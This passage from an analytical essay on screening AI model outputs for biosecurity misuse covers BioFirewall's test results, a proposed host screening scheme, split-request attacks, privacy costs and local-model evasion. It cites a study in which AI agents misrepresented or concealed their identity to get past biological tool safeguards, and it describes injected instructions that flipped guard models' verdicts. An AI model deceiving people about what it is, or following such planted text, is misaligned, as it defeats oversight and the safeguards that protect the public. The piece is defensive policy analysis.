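- **Wrongful refusals.** BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but 280 of them were the same plan with a different gene. If all 288 count as independent, the true refusal rate is probably below 1 per cent. If only the three underlying templates count, it could be as high as 63 per cent.
- **Hidden instructions.** Instructions planted in the text changed the verdicts of two open-weight language models from blocking to allowing in 8 of 12 trials each. BioFirewall was unaffected because it ignores that text.
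- **Split plans.** A monitor that combines successive requests caught all 120 attacks, which the researchers had built to match the two kinds of splitting it looks for.

Nobody tested the whole chain from a user's request to a DNA order, or the software that converts a request into a structured plan. An attacker who can make that software fill in a field incorrectly could defeat the check without manipulating the check itself.

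BioFirewall can ignore persuasive language because a genome-editing plan has separate fields for the gene, the edit and the location. A prose answer is all language, so a host that screens prose can't use this defence. BioFirewall is also open source, and someone with a design tool at home can run it without BioFirewall unless a synthesis company requires the signed record.

### A possible scheme for a host

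The following scheme is a construction from these sources. No host is known to operate it.

1. **Automatic check.** A probe or small guard model checks every exchange and passes on anything doubtful.
2. **Functional assessment.** Biological sequences go to DNA screening tools and to models that recognise particular functions. Code goes to a sandbox if it can run. For prose, a more capable model answers narrow questions about which steps the text would make possible, and can reply that it isn't sure.
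3. **Identity or purpose check.** If an answer would help with a sensitive step that also has legitimate uses, the host checks who is asking and why.
4. **Human review.** Specialists examine the cases that remain unclear, and complaints about wrongly withheld answers.

Suppose someone asks the book model why the inspector digs up the rose bed. The guard flags the answer, and the functional assessment finds that the answer would let a reader identify the gardener. The host shows it to a verified editor at the publisher but withholds it from an anonymous visitor. If a visitor claims to be writing a review, a human might decide whether to show it.

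The identity check comes most directly from DNA synthesis, where companies already check their customers. Chatbot users expect a reply within seconds, whereas someone ordering a gene may wait days, so the host would have to verify most people in advance. Steph Guerra of RAND recommended something similar for biological data, telling Axios that "tiered systems of access" could reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists.

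The host can't rely on what users say about themselves. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards built into biological tools didn't stop today's AI agents, largely because several leading models misrepresented or concealed their identity as AI systems.

The scheme would probably work best for biological designs, where some independent evidence supports the functional assessment. For prose, the second stage is another classifier, which could make the same mistakes as the first. A host could reasonably let the second stage block designs and working attacks by itself, but use it only to select prose answers for human review.

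### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

A user can divide a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Abel and colleagues suggest that DNA companies analyse a pool of orders together and predict what the pieces would form if joined. A host could likewise combine the model's recent answers to a user and assess what they make possible together.

Predicting how DNA fragments join is easier than deciding which answers belong together. A user who receives 200 answers in a month has 19,900 possible pairs (200 × 199 / 2). If one harmless pair in 10,000 looks suspicious by chance, an ordinary user would trigger about two false alarms a month. The host could avoid most of these by combining only answers that the functional assessment had already linked to the same harmful task, but it would then miss steps that looked too ordinary to flag.

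The pieces may also be spread across several companies. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of RAND's strategy, gives the example of someone who tries different models, approaches several synthesis companies and buys materials from separate vendors. Each company sees something ambiguous, and they can see the pattern only if they combine their information.

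Combining a user's outputs across conversations and hosts would reduce users' privacy. A host would have to keep conversations for longer and link them to an account, and several hosts would have to work out which of their accounts belong to the same person. The resulting record could reveal users' illnesses, legal problems or unpublished research, although nearly all of those users would have done nothing wrong. It would also be a valuable target for thieves.

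DNA companies can avoid some of this by comparing scrambled versions of short sequences, which match only if the originals are identical. That works badly for prose because two paraphrases of the same advice would produce different scrambled text. A host could instead delete the conversation and keep only a short note that an answer related to a particular step. The note would reveal less, but an investigator couldn't check whether it was right. Linking could also push people who value their privacy, including many with harmless purposes, to run models on their own computers.

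### How much misuse would screening reach?

A filter can only catch misuse that passes through it:

share caught = share passing through screened hosts × share of that misuse the filter catches

If 30 per cent of harmful use passes through screened hosts and the filter catches 90 per cent of that use, the scheme catches 27 per cent of all harmful use. The table shows how different changes would affect this hypothetical figure.

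| Situation | Harmful use passing through screened hosts | Filter catches | Share of all harmful use caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 per cent | 90 per cent | 27 per cent |
| A much more accurate filter | 30 per cent | 99 per cent | 29.7 per cent |
| More hosts take part | 40 per cent | 90 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Some misusers leave screened hosts | 20 per cent | 90 per cent | 18 per cent |

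Raising the filter's accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent would be a major technical achievement, but it would increase the share of harmful use caught by only 2.7 percentage points. Persuading hosts that handle another 10 per cent of harmful use to adopt the existing filter would add 9 points. Without wider adoption, even a perfect filter could catch no more than 30 per cent of harmful use, because the other 70 per cent bypasses it.

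Displacement lowers the figure in two ways. Some people who want to misuse a model will avoid screened hosts from the start, as in the last row. Others will go elsewhere after a host blocks them, so catching a request doesn't always prevent the harm. If 40 of every 100 blocked users find another way, the original scheme catches 27 per cent of harmful use but prevents only about 16 per cent. If some users also avoid screened hosts from the start, it prevents about 11 per cent (20 × 0.9 × 0.6).

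The share of harm prevented would be smaller still if the people who move are the most dangerous ones.

### Does local use defeat screening?

Critics can object that output screening doesn't cover people who run the model locally. The closest equivalent in DNA synthesis is the benchtop machine, but the new American policy generally requires a verified screener to authorise each job on one, while a downloaded model needs no authorisation. Better tamper resistance might close this gap, but Guerra told RAND that it's unclear whether anyone will ever achieve it.

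Screening may still be worthwhile, because DNA companies face a milder version of the same problem. An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, yet Abel and colleagues still consider screening one of the most effective places to intervene. Many users of the largest open-weight models need a host because they can't afford the hardware. These users include some of the lone, unskilled people for whom a model's help would matter most.

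I think people can avoid this kind of screening by running a model themselves, if a small model can give the advice they want or if they can rent their own servers. They can't avoid the check on a biological design this way, because they still have to get the DNA from somewhere. For the largest models, screening by hosts seems worthwhile if most of the major hosts take part, but much less so if a popular one refuses.

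RAND's August 2026 strategy addresses the problem by combining nine measures, which RAND sorts into four groups, so that it doesn't depend on any single safeguard. The strategy aims to prevent biological attacks at least ten times as deadly as the COVID-19 pandemic. The last column of the table is my own assessment.

| Purpose | Number of measures | Does it still work if the attacker runs the model locally? |
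|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Partly: controls on unpublished data and models do, but a host's filter doesn't |
| Screen products and customers for biological materials | 1 | Yes |
| Deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks | 3 | Yes |
| Monitor the use of AI models and share warning signs | 2 | Partly: suppliers may notice something, but no host sees the conversations |

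The deterrence measures matter most against states, which model safeguards barely hinder. A government might decide against a biological attack if it expected others to quickly identify it as the attacker and contain the outbreak.

RAND acknowledges that some of the measures will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. The plan also relies on the many chances to intervene along the long path from a biological design to an attack. Software attacks offer fewer chances because the attacker doesn't have to order any materials, though defenders can still repair flaws and detect intrusions. An abusive image is harmful as soon as it is generated, so there is no later stage to screen.
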